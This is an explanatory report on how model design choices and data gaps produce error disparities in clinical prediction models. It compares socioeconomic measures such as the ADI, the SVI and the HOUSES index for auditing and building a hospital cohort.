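Hooker gives training length, compression and privacy noise as examples of harmful design choices. Each can make a model worse for a small group while leaving its overall accuracy almost unchanged.

A small group adds little to the average error, so a model tends to learn the group's patterns late. Hooker cites work showing that neural networks learn unusual and under-represented examples later in training. A developer who stops training when overall performance levels off may therefore stop too soon for the small group.

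Compression makes a trained model smaller and faster. It can be done by pruning, which deletes the connections that seem to matter least, or by quantisation, which stores each of the model's numbers with fewer digits. Hooker and colleagues found that the resulting errors fell disproportionately on rare groups, because the compressed model kept its performance on the most frequent patterns. A hospital that shrinks a model to run it on a bedside device could therefore widen the gap in error rates between groups without changing the data.

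Privacy noise comes from differential privacy, a training method that limits how much anyone can learn from the model about a single patient. At each step, the method caps the influence of every record and then adds random noise. The cap reduces the influence of patients with unusual records, who would normally change the model a lot. The noise is the same size for every group, so it obscures a pattern found only in the network's 1,200 low-SES patients more easily than one found only in its 8,800 higher-SES patients. Hooker reports an experiment by Bagdasaryan and colleagues in which this kind of training reduced accuracy most for darker-skinned faces and for people who wrote in African-American English.

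A hospital can undo any of these choices without recruiting any patients, by training longer, compressing less or accepting a weaker privacy guarantee, though weakening privacy is a real sacrifice in medicine.

Hooker also describes comparing a model's predictions before and after compression to find records for review. The records on which the predictions differ are often unusual, and staff can review this short list by hand without needing group labels at the start.

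### Bias amplification

Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022), in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, tested several design choices under controlled conditions. A model amplifies bias when its predictions differ between groups by more than the labels do. For two groups and a yes-or-no label, their measure works out as:

bias amplification = ½ × (difference in predicted rates − difference in recorded rates)

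In the network's test set, 25% of low-SES patients and 16.7% of higher-SES patients returned to hospital, a difference of 8.3 points. The model flagged 30% and 25% respectively, a difference of 5 points. Its bias amplification is therefore about −1.7 points, so it slightly reduces the difference in the labels, but its balanced error rate is still 10 points higher for low-SES patients. Amplification and error gaps are separate problems, and Hall and colleagues warn that removing amplification may not make a model fair.

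The researchers used standard datasets of small pictures. They randomly sorted the picture categories into a "positive" and a "negative" class, then created two artificial groups by inverting some pictures, as in a photographic negative. This let them control exactly how strongly group and class were linked. In one experiment, 20% of the pictures in the positive class and 80% of those in the negative class were inverted. They trained neural networks to predict the class and averaged the results over at least 20 runs.

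With no link between group and class, the networks amplified nothing. With a moderate link, they consistently amplified it, and generally by more as the link grew stronger. The design of the model changed the amount:

- **Training length:** Amplification was strongest early in training, declined as accuracy rose, and crept up slightly at the end. The networks quickly became accurate on pictures that fitted the majority pattern and took much longer on those that broke it.
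- **Model capacity:** Very small networks amplified the link, probably because they relied on the easiest signal, and so did very large ones. The least amplification was somewhere in between.
- **Training set size:** Beyond a certain size, more pictures meant less amplification. Very small sets also produced little, perhaps because the networks memorised quirks and never learned the link at all.

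The best explanation for these results is that a network uses whichever signal is easier to recognise. When the researchers swapped the roles, so that the class was easy to see and the group was hard, early training dampened the link instead. Predicting readmission may resemble the original version, because insurance type or postcode can reveal a good deal about a patient's SES, while readmission itself is hard to predict. However, this is an inference from images to hospital records, and the study covered only yes-or-no image tasks with two artificial groups.

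The study supports Hooker's claim that design matters even when the data stay the same. It also partly supports the data-first view, since more data often helped. Hall and colleagues recommend tuning a model's size and training length to reduce amplification, much as developers already tune them for accuracy, though they acknowledge that this requires group labels. The two goals can also require different settings. The setting that gave the least amplification restrained the network nearly three times as strongly as the one that gave the best accuracy.

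### Is data bias easier to detect?

Data bias is easier to fix than algorithm bias when the problem is too few patients from a group that the records identify. Counting those patients takes minutes and needs no model. Fahim and colleagues note that some gaps in a dataset, such as ethnicity in skin images, are easy to spot.

They add that socioeconomic gaps are different because nobody can see them unless the dataset records SES. Collecting this information is legally and practically difficult. *What We Can’t Measure, We Can’t Understand* (2020) describes a conflict between limits on using sensitive attributes and the need for them to check for discrimination. When organisations ask people directly, the answers are often incomplete and unreliable, according to Partnership on AI's *Fairer algorithmic decision making and its consequences*, and some organisations infer people's group from indirect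 clues instead.

A count also can't show visits to other hospitals or diagnoses that doctors missed. In *Insights on the Current State and Future Outlook of AI*, an interview study, an IT professional says there is very often "a hidden bias which you cannot automatically detect". To find such faults, a developer has to compare the records with another source or ask clinicians how the entries came about.

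Developers need a trained model to test for design faults, but once they have one, they can change the training length or the model type and measure the effect on each group. This is often easier than auditing missing records. Developers who repair the model still need to understand the data, though. *A data-centric perspective to fair machine learning for healthcare* (Zhang, Gerych and Ghassemi, 2024) points out that developers can apply debiasing algorithms effectively only after recognising the underlying biases.

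Data bias is therefore easier to fix when a cohort has too few patients from a group identified by a recorded variable, but not when visits are missing or labels are faulty. Those are among the most likely problems for low-SES patients.

### "Bias in, bias out"

Even an obvious fault in the data isn't enough to predict which way a model will err. Rambachan and Roth (2020), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, show that a model trained on the results of biased decisions doesn't always repeat the bias. Under certain conditions, the more biased the human decision-maker is against a group, the more the model favours that group. They call this bias reversal.

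Their example is police searches. Officers learn whether someone carries contraband only by searching them, and they decide whom to search partly from behaviour that is never recorded. If officers search White pedestrians only when they act suspiciously, those searched are more likely to carry contraband than other White pedestrians with similar records, and a model trained on the searches will overestimate the risk of those others. If officers are so biased that they search every African American, this selection doesn't occur, and the model's estimates for African Americans are accurate and therefore lower.

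The same reasoning applies when bias leads to fewer records, which is more likely in medicine. Suppose 100 low-SES patients have identical records. Half look unwell in a way that nobody writes down, and 40% of those have a certain disease. Of the other half, 10% have it, so the true rate is 25%. Unbiased doctors would test all 100, but biased doctors set a higher bar for low-SES patients and test only the 50 who look unwell.

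| What the model learns to predict | Doctors test all 100 | Doctors test only 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Disease, using tested patients only | 25% | 40% |
| Disease, counting untested patients as healthy | 25% | 20% |
| Whether the doctor orders a test | 100% | 50% |

The first row shows bias reversal. The biased doctors' records lead the model to overestimate the risk of these patients, so it would recommend more of them for tests. In the other two rows, the model reproduces the doctors' bias and scores these patients too low.

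Bias reversal requires several assumptions. The outcome must be known only for patients whom decision-makers selected. The decision-makers must apply a different bar to one group and must use information that the records lack. The outcome must also be measured correctly, and the model's inputs must include the group or variables that reveal it. Rambachan and Roth's main proofs also assume unlimited data. They ran a simulation with records of New York police stops from 2008 to 2013, which include more than 350,000 searches, and found the predicted pattern. As they made the simulated searches more biased against African Americans, fewer African Americans landed in the top half of predicted risk when the model was trained only on searched people. The number rose when they used either of the other two kinds of label.

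A model can favour a group without serving it well. In the first row, the model's estimate becomes less accurate as the doctors become more biased, and the extra tests burden patients. The paper also doesn't claim that reversal makes a model fair.

The invented network is probably closer to the second row, because it counts patients who returned to another hospital as "not readmitted". Rambachan and Roth note that filling in missing outcomes this way is common in certain medical applications. If these patients are disproportionately low-SES, the model will inherit the bias, and recruiting more low-SES patients under the same labelling rule would make its wrong predictions more confident. In that case, the network should change the rule before recruiting.

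### Is data bias cheaper to fix?

Some data repairs take very little work. A developer can drop an exclusion rule, or replace health costs with the number of chronic conditions as the label, using records the hospital already holds. Ng also recommends identifying the kinds of cases a system gets wrong and adding examples of them, and says even a few can speed up improvement (Fortune, 2022).

According to the network's learning curve, adding 100 low-SES patients would lower that group's error rate by only about 0.3 percentage points. Cutting the gap from 10 points to about 6 would take 3,600 more patients, three times the current number. Each needs a full history and a reliable outcome, but many have had care elsewhere.

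Nieto, Larrazabal and colleagues (2021) are medical imaging researchers in Argentina who depend on public datasets because collecting and curating their own is so expensive. In *On the relationship between research parasites and fairness in machine learning*, they say they think that developers often can't obtain a perfectly balanced dataset, since health records reflect the inequalities of the society that produced them, and that changes to the algorithm can help in those cases. A developer interviewed for *Practical, epistemic and normative implications of algorithmic bias in healthcare artificial intelligence* likewise said, "we're using the data we can get".

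Collecting data cheaply can also cause harm. After researchers showed that face-recognition systems made more errors on darker faces, companies retrained them on more diverse images, and the systems improved. But Prospect's *How to make better algorithms* recounts an allegation that Google sent contractors to photograph dark-skinned homeless people in exchange for $5 gift cards.

Design changes mostly take staff time and computing. For a small model like the network's, trying a second model type or a longer training run might take days. Methods that need each patient's SES add the work of recording it, but so does deliberately recruiting low-SES patients. No study seems to have compared the costs of the two kinds of repair for the same model, so the comparison rests on reasoning. That reasoning supports Hooker's view whenever the data repair means finding new patients, and the data-first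 view when it means a better label or a looser exclusion rule.

### Is it less costly in accuracy?

The main evidence comes from chest X-rays. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild*, trained 3,456 models on images from a Boston hospital to recognise four findings. They compared ordinary training with five alternatives, including these:

- Resampling draws images from small groups more often.
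- Group-robust training gives the most weight to whichever group currently has the highest error.
- Adversarial training adds a second network that tries to guess the patient's group from the first network's internal numbers, and trains the first network to defeat it.

Under ordinary training, the rates of errors most likely to delay treatment, such as missing a disease or calling a sick patient healthy, differed by up to 30 percentage points between age groups. The rate of missed enlarged hearts differed by 20 points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 or over. Group-robust and adversarial training could both close that gap with a similar AUROC, and the pattern held for other findings and groups.

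This is evidence against the idea that fixing the model always reduces accuracy. But AUROC measures only how well a model ranks patients, and other measures got worse. For images labelled "no finding", models with smaller gaps between age groups tended to have larger gaps in calibration, which is how closely predicted probabilities match actual frequencies (correlation −0.85). They also had lower precision on average, so a larger share of the patients they called healthy were ill. If staff use the predicted probability to decide who gets a follow-up call, worse calibration for one group could harm patients.

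Setting a separate threshold for each group makes the trade-off clearer. Suppose the network lowers the threshold for low-SES patients until it misses 25% of their readmissions, the same as for higher-SES patients, and their false alarm rate rises from 20% to 35%. It would catch 15 more of the 100 low-SES patients who return, but raise 45 more false alarms. The group's balanced error rate would still be 30%, and the model would be no better at distinguishing patients who return from those who don't. The change might be worthwhile if the follow-up is a phone call, but not if it is a bed.

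Other design changes do not trade accuracy for equality between groups. Replacing a model that is too simple can reduce errors for every group. In the AEquity study, changing the type of image model helped Black patients with a collapsed lung more than changing the data did. Accuracy falls mostly when developers force equality on a model that already performs as well as its records allow.

Data repairs carry risks too. Learning curves suggest that adding patients from the same population will usually lower the group's error, but Tan and colleagues found that adding patients from another hospital sometimes lowered accuracy. Balancing the data can also fail. *Bias in the Machine?* (Arriagada-Bruneau, 2026) describes a study by Degelin and colleagues of a language model that recommended research grants. Bias against Black lead researchers persisted after the data were balanced, and Asian and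 Hispanic researchers then received disproportionately low-value recommendations.

Resampling is also a doubtful example of fixing the data. If the network copied each low-SES record seven times, the effect on a logistic regression would be the same as counting that group's errors seven times during training. Copying adds no patients, so the model learns nothing new about low-SES patients and may fit the quirks of the 1,200 it has. Yang and colleagues sensibly put resampling and group-robust training in the same category. Their study compares ways of using the same images, so it can't show whether adding new patients would have worked better.

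The wider literature doesn't establish whether data bias is easier to fix. In *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare*, Gadhoumi, Senior and colleagues (2026) reviewed 35 clinical studies published up to November 2022. Ten changed the data before training, mostly by resampling or reweighting, and nine changed the training itself. Every study in both sets reported success. The three reported failures all came from other approaches, such as including race as a variable or recalibrating the output afterwards. But each study used its own standard of success, and the reviewers suspect that researchers publish successes more readily than failures. They conclude that this evidence isn't enough to rank the methods. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) reports that the standard techniques often have little practical impact and can even widen the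 gaps they are meant to close.

The claim that data bias is easier to fix has some support where accuracy is concerned. New patients from the target population are the safest data to add, while constraints on the model often worsen some measure of performance, even if it isn't the headline figure. But the claim fails as a general rule, because some algorithm bias disappears when developers choose a better model.

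### Do data repairs last longer?

Yang and colleagues also tested their Boston models on X-rays from other hospitals. Models that were more accurate in Boston were generally more accurate elsewhere, but models that were fairer in Boston were not reliably fairer elsewhere. For each of 16 combinations of finding and patient group, the researchers checked whether the models with smaller gaps in Boston also had smaller gaps elsewhere. The relationship was reversed in five combinations and weak in three more. For fluid around the lungs across age groups, it was very strong, with a correlation of 0.98.

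In a separate test, a model trained on X-rays from Stanford called sick men and sick women healthy at almost the same rate. In Boston, that error rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 points for men, leaving a gap of 3.2 points.

These results count against resampling as well as model-side repairs, since the comparison included both. The models that stayed fairest at new hospitals were often those whose internal representations encoded the least information about a patient's age, race or sex. Adversarial training is designed to reduce this information, so a well-chosen model-side repair may keep a model fairer at new hospitals than rebalancing the dataset would.

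*FAST-CAD* (2025) combined adversarial and group-robust training in a contactless tool for diagnosing strokes. It reports a test on 860 people from rural areas whom the researchers recorded at home with ordinary cameras. The AUROC fell by 7.4%, the smallest drop among the methods compared, and was 81.9% for the worst-served group. This is encouraging, but the test didn't include a version trained on additional rural patients, which is the comparison needed to test the data-first view.

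None of the 35 studies in Gadhoumi and colleagues' review had tested its repair in real care, so there is little evidence on how well the repairs work over time. A better cohort has an advantage over a constraint because the network can reuse it for its next model and for other outcomes, provided the patients resemble those the later models will serve. If the network recruited its 3,600 extra patients from one clinic in one city, the repair might last no longer than a threshold adjustment.

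## Choosing a measure of patients' social circumstances

The network must decide which patients have low SES before it can measure its error gap or recruit more of them, but hospital records rarely contain that information. In *Socioeconomic status measure helps researchers develop artificial intelligence models*, Mayo Clinic pediatrician and researcher Young Juhn describes the lack of reliable data on individual patients' SES as a major challenge. Several substitutes exist, but they classify the same patients differently, so the choice affects the size of the measured gap, how many patients to recruit and which neighbourhoods to recruit them from.

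### Social determinants or race?

Hospitals routinely record race, so developers often use it to check whether a cohort resembles the target population. Tina Hernandez-Boussard, a professor of medicine at Stanford, argues that race has been an "insufficient proxy" for social determinants in many medical algorithms. In an interview with Stanford Medicine, Hernandez-Boussard gives the example of eGFR, a formula that estimates kidney function from creatinine, a waste product in the blood. Doctors assumed that African American patients had more muscle and therefore naturally higher creatinine, which led them to miss kidney disease in those patients. The calculator for vaginal birth after a caesarean also corrected for race, but researchers found that chronic high blood pressure explained the differences behind the correction.

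Both examples use race as an input to a formula, not to check a cohort, but the objection still partly applies. A cohort can match the population's racial make-up exactly and still contain almost no poor patients, for instance if all the patients had insurance through an employer. A model trained on it would learn little about people who miss appointments because they have no car.

Recorded race is also unreliable. *Role and Use of Race in AI/ML Models Related to Health* (Were, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that US administrative databases record the wrong race more often for non-white patients, and that the share of missing entries varies widely between racial groups. The quality of an entry can depend on whether the patient or a member of staff supplied it. Categories also differ between countries and change over time; for example, the US government recently added "Middle Eastern or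 North African". An apparent mismatch between a cohort and the census may therefore result from how race was recorded.

Some racial differences in health shrink or disappear once researchers account for social conditions. Abdul-Mutakabbir (2025), in *Area-based Deprivation Indices and Healthcare-Associated Infections*, describes a study of MRSA, a bacterium that resists common antibiotics. Black patients were more likely to have caught it in health care, but the association disappeared when the researchers accounted for a score of neighbourhood disadvantage. A model cited by Were and colleagues predicted hospital deaths among Black patients more accurately after its developers added location, income, wealth, language and education.

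The neighbourhood score in the MRSA study may capture part of racism's effect, because segregation and unequal incomes are among the reasons that Black patients live in disadvantaged neighbourhoods. Abdul-Mutakabbir interprets the result this way. A hospital that considered neighbourhoods but not race could attribute to poverty a difference caused by discrimination.

Other harms don't depend on money. A blood-oxygen monitor that misreads dark skin misreads it in rich patients too, so an audit by income alone could miss the error. Were and colleagues warn that discarding race can sometimes do more harm, because race may be correlated with differences in health that other variables don't capture. They recommend using race as a variable only when it improves fairness and its role is clear.

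There is little reason to choose between race and social circumstances when checking a cohort, because they do not overlap closely enough for one to replace the other. *Social Risk at Individual vs Neighborhood Levels and Health Care Use* (Knox, Tucher and colleagues, 2025) studied 13,527 people on Medicaid in Northern California and found that 62% of the Black members and 32% of the White members lived in the least-resourced neighbourhoods. An audit by race alone would also have hidden the difference that the AEquity study found between Black patients on Medicaid and Black patients with private insurance.

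### The Mayo Clinic proposal

Juhn addresses the missing data with the HOUSES index, which estimates a household's SES from its home. Hospitals nearly always have a patient's address, and US counties keep records of homes for property tax.

Juhn's team published the original study in 2011. According to *Socioeconomic Inequities in Preemptive Kidney Transplantation and Graft Survival*, the team started with 14 variables and used factor analysis, which finds variables that rise and fall together, to narrow them to four: the home's value, floor area, number of bedrooms and number of bathrooms. They left out home ownership because adding it barely changed the results.

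*A Novel Socioeconomic Measure Using Individual Housing Data in Cardiovascular Outcome Research* and Mayo Clinic's *FAQ* describe the calculation:

1. Take the patient's address on the date that matters, such as the date of a heart attack, and turn it into a point on the map.
2. Find the parcel of land at that point and use its number to look up the county assessor's record.
3. Convert each of the four items into a z-score, which is the number of standard deviations above or below the county average.
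4. Add the four z-scores and rank the totals. Researchers usually count the lowest quarter as low SES.

Suppose a home has 900 square feet in a county where the average is 1,800 and the standard deviation is 600. Its z-score for floor area is −1.5. If its other three z-scores are −1.2, −1.0 and −1.25, the total is −4.95, which would put the home well inside the lowest quarter.

John Halamka, the president of Mayo Clinic Platform, the clinic's data and AI business, has promoted the HOUSES index as a way to bring social conditions into clinical AI. In *When AI Meets SDOH*, he and Cerrato cite a study of kidney transplants in which patients in the upper three quarters of HOUSES scores had a 53% lower risk of losing the new kidney than those in the lowest quarter. They concede that even an algorithm with every conceivable social variable might not reduce disparities, because patients may be unable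 to get to the clinic that offers the recommended test.

Juhn's team then used HOUSES to look for bias in two AI models that predicted which children with persistent asthma would have an attack within a year. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Identifying Social Determinants of Health* (Razzano, 2026), a review of such studies, reports that the balanced error rate was 1.35 times as high for children in the lowest HOUSES quarter as for the others. That ratio is for the first model, whose rates were 53% and 39%. The second model's ratio was 1.25. Neither model did better than guessing for children in the lowest quarter.

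The team also found a possible reason. In the training data, 41% of low-SES children had no record of asthma severity, compared with 24% of the others. Some children met the criteria for asthma but had no diagnosis.

The test was very small. Only 15 of the children with a HOUSES score were in the lowest quarter, and eight had an attack. If the first model had classified one more of those eight correctly, its balanced error rate for the group would have fallen by 6 points. The result shows how to use the index for such a check, but it is weak evidence of how large the bias was.

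The researchers also tried the ADI, which scores neighbourhoods. Only six test children lived in the most deprived quarter of US neighbourhoods and none of them had an attack, so they could not calculate a false negative rate or a balanced error rate for that group. The ADI was also missing for 42 of the 113 test children, compared with six for HOUSES.

Part of HOUSES's apparent advantage comes from the comparison group. The study ranked neighbourhoods against the whole country, and few neighbourhoods near Mayo Clinic are among the country's most deprived. HOUSES ranks homes within a county, so even the richest county has a lowest quarter. Ranking neighbourhoods within the state would probably have put more children in the low-SES group.

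Mayo Clinic has continued to promote the index. According to Mayo Clinic (2025), researchers had used it to study more than 65 health outcomes. In 2026 the programme proposed that Medicare use it when rating and paying private insurers. Mayo Clinic's *Discover the HOUSES Platform* (2026) claims an advantage over the ADI in the dementia study, where the two measures sometimes disagreed about whether the models made more errors for low-SES patients. It calls HOUSES "directionally correct" for all four model types, which assumes that the true error rate was higher for low-SES patients in all four. That may be so, but finding the bias that its developers expected doesn't prove that a measure is accurate. Mayo Clinic also sells HOUSES as a service, so independent comparisons would be valuable.

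### The candidates compared

The candidate measures differ mainly in whether they describe a person, a home or an area. Most area scores cover either a census tract, which has about 4,000 people, or a block group, which is part of a tract and has 600 to 3,000 people. Everyone in the area gets the same score.

| Measure | What it contains | What it describes | Where it comes from | How often it is missing | How it can mislead |
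|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Household income, often relative to the poverty line | Household | Questions to the patient | Usually, in hospital records | Ignores savings and local prices |
| Education | Highest level completed | Person | Questions to the patient | Usually, in hospital records | Means little under age 25 and doesn't change when someone loses a job |
| Insurance type | Private, Medicaid, Medicare or none | Person | Billing record | Rarely | Medicare covers rich and poor, and Medicaid rules differ by state |
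| Screening questions | Trouble with bills, food, housing or transport | Person | Questionnaire | For half to four-fifths of patients in two large studies | People in greatest need answer less often |
| ADI | 17 census items on income, education, work and housing | Block group | Address | About 5%, sometimes 15% or more | Poor areas with expensive homes look well off |
| Social Vulnerability Index (SVI) | 16 census items, including age, disability and minority status | Census tract | Address | When the address can't be placed on a map | Mixes poverty with age, disability and race |
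| Social Deprivation Index (SDI) | 7 census items, including poverty, schooling and car ownership | Usually a census tract | Address | About 5% | Hides differences between neighbours |
| HOUSES | Value, floor area, bedrooms and bathrooms | Home | Address and property tax records | About 5% | Ignores family size and can't tell flats in one building apart |

Income and education are the most familiar measures, and large studies show that they matter. In *Validating 8 Area-Based Measures of Social Risk for Predicting Health and Mortality*, Limburg, Rehkopf and colleagues (2025) matched the records of more than 2.8 million primary care patients to their answers to the US Census Bureau. Education and income relative to the poverty line predicted deaths better than any area score did. But those census answers are confidential and an ordinary hospital can't look them up, so the network would have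 to ask its patients about their income and education.

Insurance type is the easiest measure to obtain because hospitals need it for billing, and it is closely related to access to care. However, each category is broad. Nearly all Americans over 65 have Medicare, so that category would give almost no information about the finances of the older patients who make up much of a readmission model's population.

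Screening questions are the most direct measure of the problems that a hospital could help with. Knox and colleagues used a telephone questionnaire that asked, among other things, whether people had trouble paying for basics, feared running out of food, worried about their housing, or had missed appointments for lack of transport. One problem in any of these areas counted as a social risk, and 36.5% of the members reported at least one. Administrators estimated that about half of the people offered the questionnaire completed it.

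Screening for social risks is often patchy in ordinary practice. Bensken, McGrath and colleagues (2023), in *Area-level social determinants of health and individual-level social risks*, examined 1.33 million adults who used US community health centres in 2021. Staff had screened only 18% of them within the previous year, and the share ranged from 0% to 95% between organisations. After adjustment for patients' characteristics, the organisation still explained 55% of the variation in who was screened. Uninsured patients and those below the poverty line were less likely to have been screened. *Research Discovery*, Souers's summary of a Mayo Clinic study, also reports that many of the people with the greatest needs were less likely to complete such surveys.

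The answers are therefore not missing at random. If the network treated "not screened" as "no social risk", it would count some of its poorest patients as well off.

### How the area scores work, and why they disagree

The Area Deprivation Index (ADI) combines 17 items from the American Community Survey, the US Census Bureau's continuous household survey. They include poverty, unemployment, schooling, rent, home values and access to a car. The index uses a weighted sum of these items to rank census block groups from least to most deprived. Users see a national percentile or a state decile, but not the underlying score. The usual version, published by the University of Wisconsin, does not rank block groups with fewer than 30 homes or 100 people, or where more than a third of the residents live in institutions or other shared quarters.

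The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention designed the SVI to find places that would need help in a disaster. It ranks each tract on every item and adds up the ranks, so all items count equally. Some items measure poverty, while others count older people, children, people with disabilities, people who speak little English and members of minority groups. A network that chose the SVI as an alternative to race would still be measuring race in part. The network could use only the index's socioeconomic theme, which has its own score.

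The SDI is simpler. It uses seven items (poverty, schooling, employment, single-parent families, renting, crowding and car ownership) and does not include house prices.

Rollings, Noppert and colleagues (2023), in *Comparison of two area-level socioeconomic deprivation indices*, compared the ADI and the SVI across 71,724 census tracts, averaging the ADI's block-group scores to match the SVI's tracts. The correlation was 0.51, where 1 would mean the two indices ranked the tracts identically and 0 would mean their rankings were unrelated. When the researchers sorted the tracts into tenths on each index, only 44.4% fell in the same or neighbouring tenths, and 6.3% were at least six tenths apart.

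The worst disagreements ran mostly one way. Of the tracts in the most vulnerable tenth by the SVI, 19.4% were in the least deprived 40% by the ADI. The reverse happened in only 1.3% of the ADI's most deprived tenth. The researchers compared the 1,391 tracts that looked poor only on the SVI with the tracts that looked poor on both:

| Typical tract | Poor on SVI only | Poor on both |
|---|---|---|
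| Median home value | $426,247 | $77,031 |
| Median monthly rent | $1,140 | $736 |
| Median family income | $45,892 | $35,989 |
| Homes that are owner-occupied | 24.6% | 44.0% |
| Crowded households | 16.9% | 6.6% |

These are crowded neighbourhoods of renters in expensive places, with some of the highest rates in California, New York and Massachusetts. The families earn somewhat more but pay much higher rents. The ADI counts high rents and home values as signs of advantage, although few residents own their homes. A hospital in such a city could conclude from the ADI that it had hardly any deprived patients.

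How well the Area Deprivation Index (ADI) works in rural areas depends on the version. Limburg and colleagues found that the Wisconsin version did not predict high blood pressure in small towns and rural areas, while the version by the index's original developer, Gopal Singh, predicted it much better. They explain that Singh's version standardises the index's items and the Wisconsin version does not. Without standardisation, an item in dollars can vary by hundreds of thousands while a percentage varies by at most 100, so home values can outweigh poverty rates in the score. Cheap rural housing could then make an area look deprived whatever its residents' health. Two papers that both report "ADI" may therefore have used quite different scores.

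### What an area score reveals about one patient

Even a good area score describes an average across the area's residents. Bensken and colleagues tested whether the ADI, the SDI and a third index could identify patients with social risks among the 244,155 screened patients. They chose the best cut-off for each index on 70% of these patients and applied it to the other 30%. The AUROC was between 0.47 and 0.49, no better than guessing. The predictions were right for 63% to 68% of patients. Since only about 25% reported a risk, predicting no risk for everyone would have been right about 75% of the time.

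That result probably understates how informative neighbourhood would be in a typical hospital. About half of the patients were below the poverty line, so the researchers were trying to distinguish among poor people, and the patients with answers were not a representative sample. Neighbourhood would probably be more informative in a population with a wider range of incomes.

The California results, also limited to Medicaid members, are only slightly more favourable to area scores. Knox and colleagues found that 40.1% of people in the least-resourced neighbourhoods reported a social risk, compared with 33.8% elsewhere. Most people lived elsewhere, so 53% of those who reported a risk lived there too. If the network recruited only from deprived neighbourhoods, it could miss more than half of the patients it sought. *Performance of 2-Stage Health-Related Social Needs Screening Using Area-Level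 Measures* (2025) found that deciding whom to screen by neighbourhood poverty was "suboptimal" for a similar reason.

Limburg and colleagues provide the best counterargument. In their data, area scores also correlated only weakly with patients' own education, poverty and occupation (0.11 to 0.33). But the area scores generally predicted high blood pressure, diabetes and chronic kidney disease better than those individual measures did, and the ADI was the most consistent across groups of patients. Living in a deprived neighbourhood seems to affect health, or to be associated with things that do, beyond what a person's own schooling or income would predict.

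The two findings are compatible. An area score is a poor guide to whether a particular patient can afford food, so it is a mistake to use it as a stand-in for personal circumstances, but it can still be a good guide to disease in a population.

Personal and neighbourhood measures may each be associated with some outcomes but not others. In the California study, both personal and neighbourhood risk were associated with about a quarter more emergency visits, but neither was clearly associated with more hospital admissions. The invented network should therefore check whether its chosen measure is related to readmission and to missing records among its own patients.

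### Where HOUSES falls short

HOUSES avoids the averaging problem for detached houses, but it measures the home rather than the person. Mayo Clinic acknowledges that it doesn't adjust for family size, so six people in a four-bedroom house score the same as a couple in an identical house. Condominiums can have their own records, but the data don't include the size or value of individual rented flats. In a large apartment building, the index can't distinguish a tenant who shares one room from one who lives alone in the best flat.

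Homes are ranked within their county because Mayo Clinic argues that housing costs are the main reason the cost of living differs between regions, so a home should be compared with others in the same market. This solves the ADI's problem with expensive cities. However, a family in the lowest quarter of a wealthy county may be better off than one in the middle of a poor county, which matters if the network's hospitals are in several counties.

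Few patients lack a HOUSES score, but they are concentrated in certain groups. Among 120,622 Mayo Clinic patients, 5.4% had no HOUSES score and 5.8% had no ADI. HOUSES excludes post office boxes, shelters, hospitals and nursing homes, though it can use an earlier home address for people who have moved into an institution. Excluding shelters is sensible because a shelter's floor area is not a measure of its residents' circumstances, but it also removes many homeless patients from the analysis. Area scores can also miss people without a permanent address. *Geographic disparities in physical and mental health comorbidities and socioeconomic status*, a study of Medicaid patients in Utah, could not map 6.1% of addresses and suggests that some of the most deprived people, who have no permanent address, may be under-represented.

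If 5.4% of the network's 10,000 training patients had no score, that would be 540 patients, nearly half as many as the 1,200 it counts as low-SES. Deleting them could noticeably change who is in the cohort.

### Social facts in clinical notes

Doctors and nurses often write down details of patients' lives that no form asks about. A note may mention that a patient sleeps in a car or skips insulin to save money. Language models and simpler text-reading programs can search for these statements and turn them into variables, such as "unstable housing: yes".

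Notes can contain much more information than coded records. In earlier work by Juhn's group, diagnosis codes identified only 31% of the children who met the criteria for asthma, while a program that read the notes identified 81%. But asthma is a medical condition, and staff probably write about it more systematically than about rent.

Evidence on AI that identifies patients' social risks is limited. Razzano's review found 17 studies of such AI among low-income patients in US health systems, published up to January 2026. Only five used text-reading methods. Few of the 17 tested their models on patients from another health system, and several reported that accuracy differed between racial or socioeconomic groups. Razzano searched four databases but not the main computing ones, so the review will have missed some technical work on language models.

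One of the more careful studies in the review did not depend on patients mentioning a problem to a doctor. Grant and colleagues (2024) trained a model on the health records of 11,999 adults with several chronic conditions to predict who would report food insecurity, financial distress or unstable housing. Its AUROC was 0.68 and was similar across racial and ethnic groups. This is clearly better than the area scores achieved in the health centres, although the patients were different, but it is still too weak to label individuals reliably.

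Another approach in the 2025 literature uses *computable social phenotypes*, which are rules that combine several entries in a record to infer a social need. Like text extraction, these rules can use only what somebody noticed and recorded. A patient with few visits has few notes, and a program that finds no social need in them can't tell whether the patient has none or nobody recorded it. If the network used extraction to define its low-SES group, it would tend to leave out patients who rarely see a doctor, and missing care is one of the suspected causes of its error gap.

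If a tool extracts facts less accurately from some groups' notes, its mistakes will distort the variable that the network uses to look for bias. Before relying on the tool, the network should measure its error rates for each racial and insurance group by having people read a sample of notes, including notes in which the tool found nothing. Extracted facts are currently more useful for adding detail to another measure than for replacing it.

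### Rules for choosing

No measure is best for every model, but the evidence supports some practical rules:

1. **Start from the suspected cause of the errors.** If patients' records are incomplete because they get care in several places, insurance type and unstable housing are closer to the cause than the size of a home. If the concern is pollution or distance from a clinic, an area measure is the natural choice.
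2. **Use a measure that is available for the target population as well as the cohort.** Screening answers from a fifth of patients can't show what share of the whole population is poor. Address-based scores can cover nearly everyone.
3. **Combine a personal or household measure with an area one, and keep race.** *Beyond biological risk*, a 2026 study of kidney transplants in children, used HOUSES together with the ADI and another area score. The network could do the same and also compare error rates by insurance type and race. If the gap appears on only one measure, that is a clue to its cause.
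4. **Keep patients without a score as a separate group.** The network should report their number and their error rate. It should not drop them or assign them the average.
5. **Choose the comparison group deliberately.** County rankings suit a network in one housing market. For a network that covers rich and poor counties, state or national rankings are a useful second check. The documentation should name the exact version of the index and its year.
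6. **Use the address from the time of the care.** People move, sometimes because they have lost a job or become ill. HOUSES has property data from 2004 to 2025, according to Mayo Clinic, so older records need not be matched to today's addresses.
7. **Fix the cut-off before looking at the errors.** Liu and colleagues counted the most deprived quarter as low-SES on the national ADI, the most deprived three tenths on the state ADI, and the lowest quarter on HOUSES. All are defensible, but a developer who tries several and reports one can make a gap look larger or smaller. The low-SES group must also contain enough patients who had the outcome, as the six children in the asthma study show.

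## Measuring representativeness and building the cohort

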